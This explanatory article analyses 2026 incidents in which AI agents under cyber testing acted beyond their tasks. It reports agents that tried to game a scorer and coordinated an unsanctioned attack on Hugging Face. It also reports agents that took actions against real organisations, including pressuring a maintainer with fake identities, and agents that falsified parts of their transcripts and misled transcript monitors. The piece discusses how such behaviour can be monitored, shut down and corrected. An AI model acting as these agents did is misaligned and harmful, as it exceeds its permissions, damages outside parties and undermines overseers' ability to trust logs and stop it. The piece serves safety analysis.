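Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). But given the security he commonly sees, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

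### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, intending each to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found one another through an improvised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 joined the attack, which no human had told them to carry out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

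The attack grew out of an attempt to cheat. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents soon found a way to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the scoring software would also check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI says a primary driver was looking up solutions online, though it also describes agents that kept attacking because of their beliefs about the scorer. The two accounts may partly describe different agents or different stages of the incident.

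METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 full records of agents' work. They could not read it all, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The counts are therefore approximate, and the conclusion about motive is less certain than the fact that the attack took place.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how they had found the answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Messages had spread this false belief to hundreds of agents, which acted on it for days. Some recognised that attacking an outside company was beyond their task but joined in anyway. In a group of 700 human specialists, somebody would probably have warned Hugging Face.

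### What was the "single system"?

Ziosi and colleagues treat defining a system's boundaries as part of planning a risk assessment, before estimating the risk. In this case, OpenAI had set up separate agents with separate tasks, but many of them adopted a common purpose during the test, which changed the system's boundary.

An internal research model drove most of the attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

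It is better to assess the whole group than to test one isolated agent, which would understate the group's ability. But the agents were far from fully coordinated, so counting them as 700 hackers would overstate it. One agent did much of the organising, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Others duplicated effort, got in each other's way or ignored requests to pause.

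The right boundary for an assessment depends on its purpose. To estimate what agents can achieve, an assessor should include all the instances that could exchange information, even if the operator has told them not to. To estimate how readily agents will break rules, it makes more sense to study the model, since every copy had the same training. An emergency shutdown has to cover all the models and shared services involved.

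### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

Agents can cooperate without running at the same time. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

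One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. In effect, resources passed from one run to another, so shutting down one instance would not have removed what it had already passed on.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These figures suggest a real difference between models, but 9 in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere, because some of the runs influenced others. In some runs, faulty instructions led agents to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, but this can't fully explain the actions, because agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions.

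The problem has not clearly gone away in newer models. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Rare behaviour at scale

Suppose a worker does something dangerous on one working day in 10,000. That is about once in a forty-year career, and most employers would never see it. A company could run a model a million times in a day. If the model does something dangerous in one run in 10,000, those million runs will produce about 100 cases.

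Unauthorised action that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in each run is also hard to find in advance. A developer who tests the model 10,000 times has a 37% chance of seeing no cases, and would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The tests also have to resemble the situations the model will meet in use.

Unauthorised action can look rare when the rate is calculated over many transcripts that gave the model little opportunity for it. After discovering that its models had broken into outside systems during cyber tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four such incidents, involving seven runs, or one run in 69 million. Most of those transcripts gave the model no comparable opportunity. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which Anthropic thought the model might have had internet access. It found six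 of the seven runs, or one in 23,500.

When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. In the simplest terms,

overall rate = frequency of the situation × chance of harm in that situation.

A low overall rate of misbehaviour may mean that a model nearly always behaves well, or that it has seldom been in a situation where it behaves badly. The difference matters when many copies run. If each run had an independent one in 10,000 chance of misbehaving, a million runs would nearly always produce between 70 and 130 cases. If a particular situation triggers the misbehaviour, there may be no cases for months, then thousands on the day a configuration error puts many copies in that situation. Anthropic saw a small version of this when four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 on the same test all attacked the same real company,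 although each was working alone, unlike the OpenAI agents.

### Correcting every copy at once

Uniformity and central records can also help the operator. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for one kind of behaviour. AISI stopped all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. OpenAI (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, it deactivated and encrypted the internal model and restricted researchers' access to it. Deactivating a model can stop all the agents that run on it, whereas arresting one human hacker doesn't stop others with the same training.

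Retraining can also change every copy of a model. In Anthropic's simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took the harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement, but every copy of the new models shares the remaining tendency.

Central control works only if somebody uses it in time. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents using a message board but decided the test didn't need to stop. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using, which wiped the board. This didn't change the model's behaviour, and by 8 July the agents had made a new board. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, 22 days after the alert.

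The delay before a shutdown can matter more than the rate of dangerous cases. If a million runs a day produce 100 dangerous cases, shutting down an hour after the first alert limits further cases to about four, while waiting 22 days allows 2,200.

Logs can fail as well. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, so the company did not discover an incident from January until August. Anthropic also tested monitors that check transcripts afterwards, including the model's written reasoning. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation persuaded them. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. An operator is safer with several kinds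 of check, preferably including some that do not rely on the model's explanation.

### When the operator loses control of the weights

A developer can correct, monitor or shut down only the copies of a model it controls. In April 2026, unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). A company can revoke access to a model running on its own servers, but if thieves copy the weights, they can run the model elsewhere, where the company can't monitor or correct it. When OpenAI tightened control over its weights after the July attack, it therefore also protected its ability to use every other safeguard.

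Releasing a model's weights openly has the same effect as someone stealing them. The developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder reports that the gap was about seven months on full simulated attacks, though this estimate comes from fewer tests.

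Haigh expects open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. If he is right, restrictions on today's leading models will have given defenders perhaps a year to prepare. The NCSC advises organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, remove unnecessary connections to the internet and watch continuously for intruders. Whoever controls a model's weights, these measures reduce an attacker's chance of success and make it more likely that the first failed attempt ends the attack.
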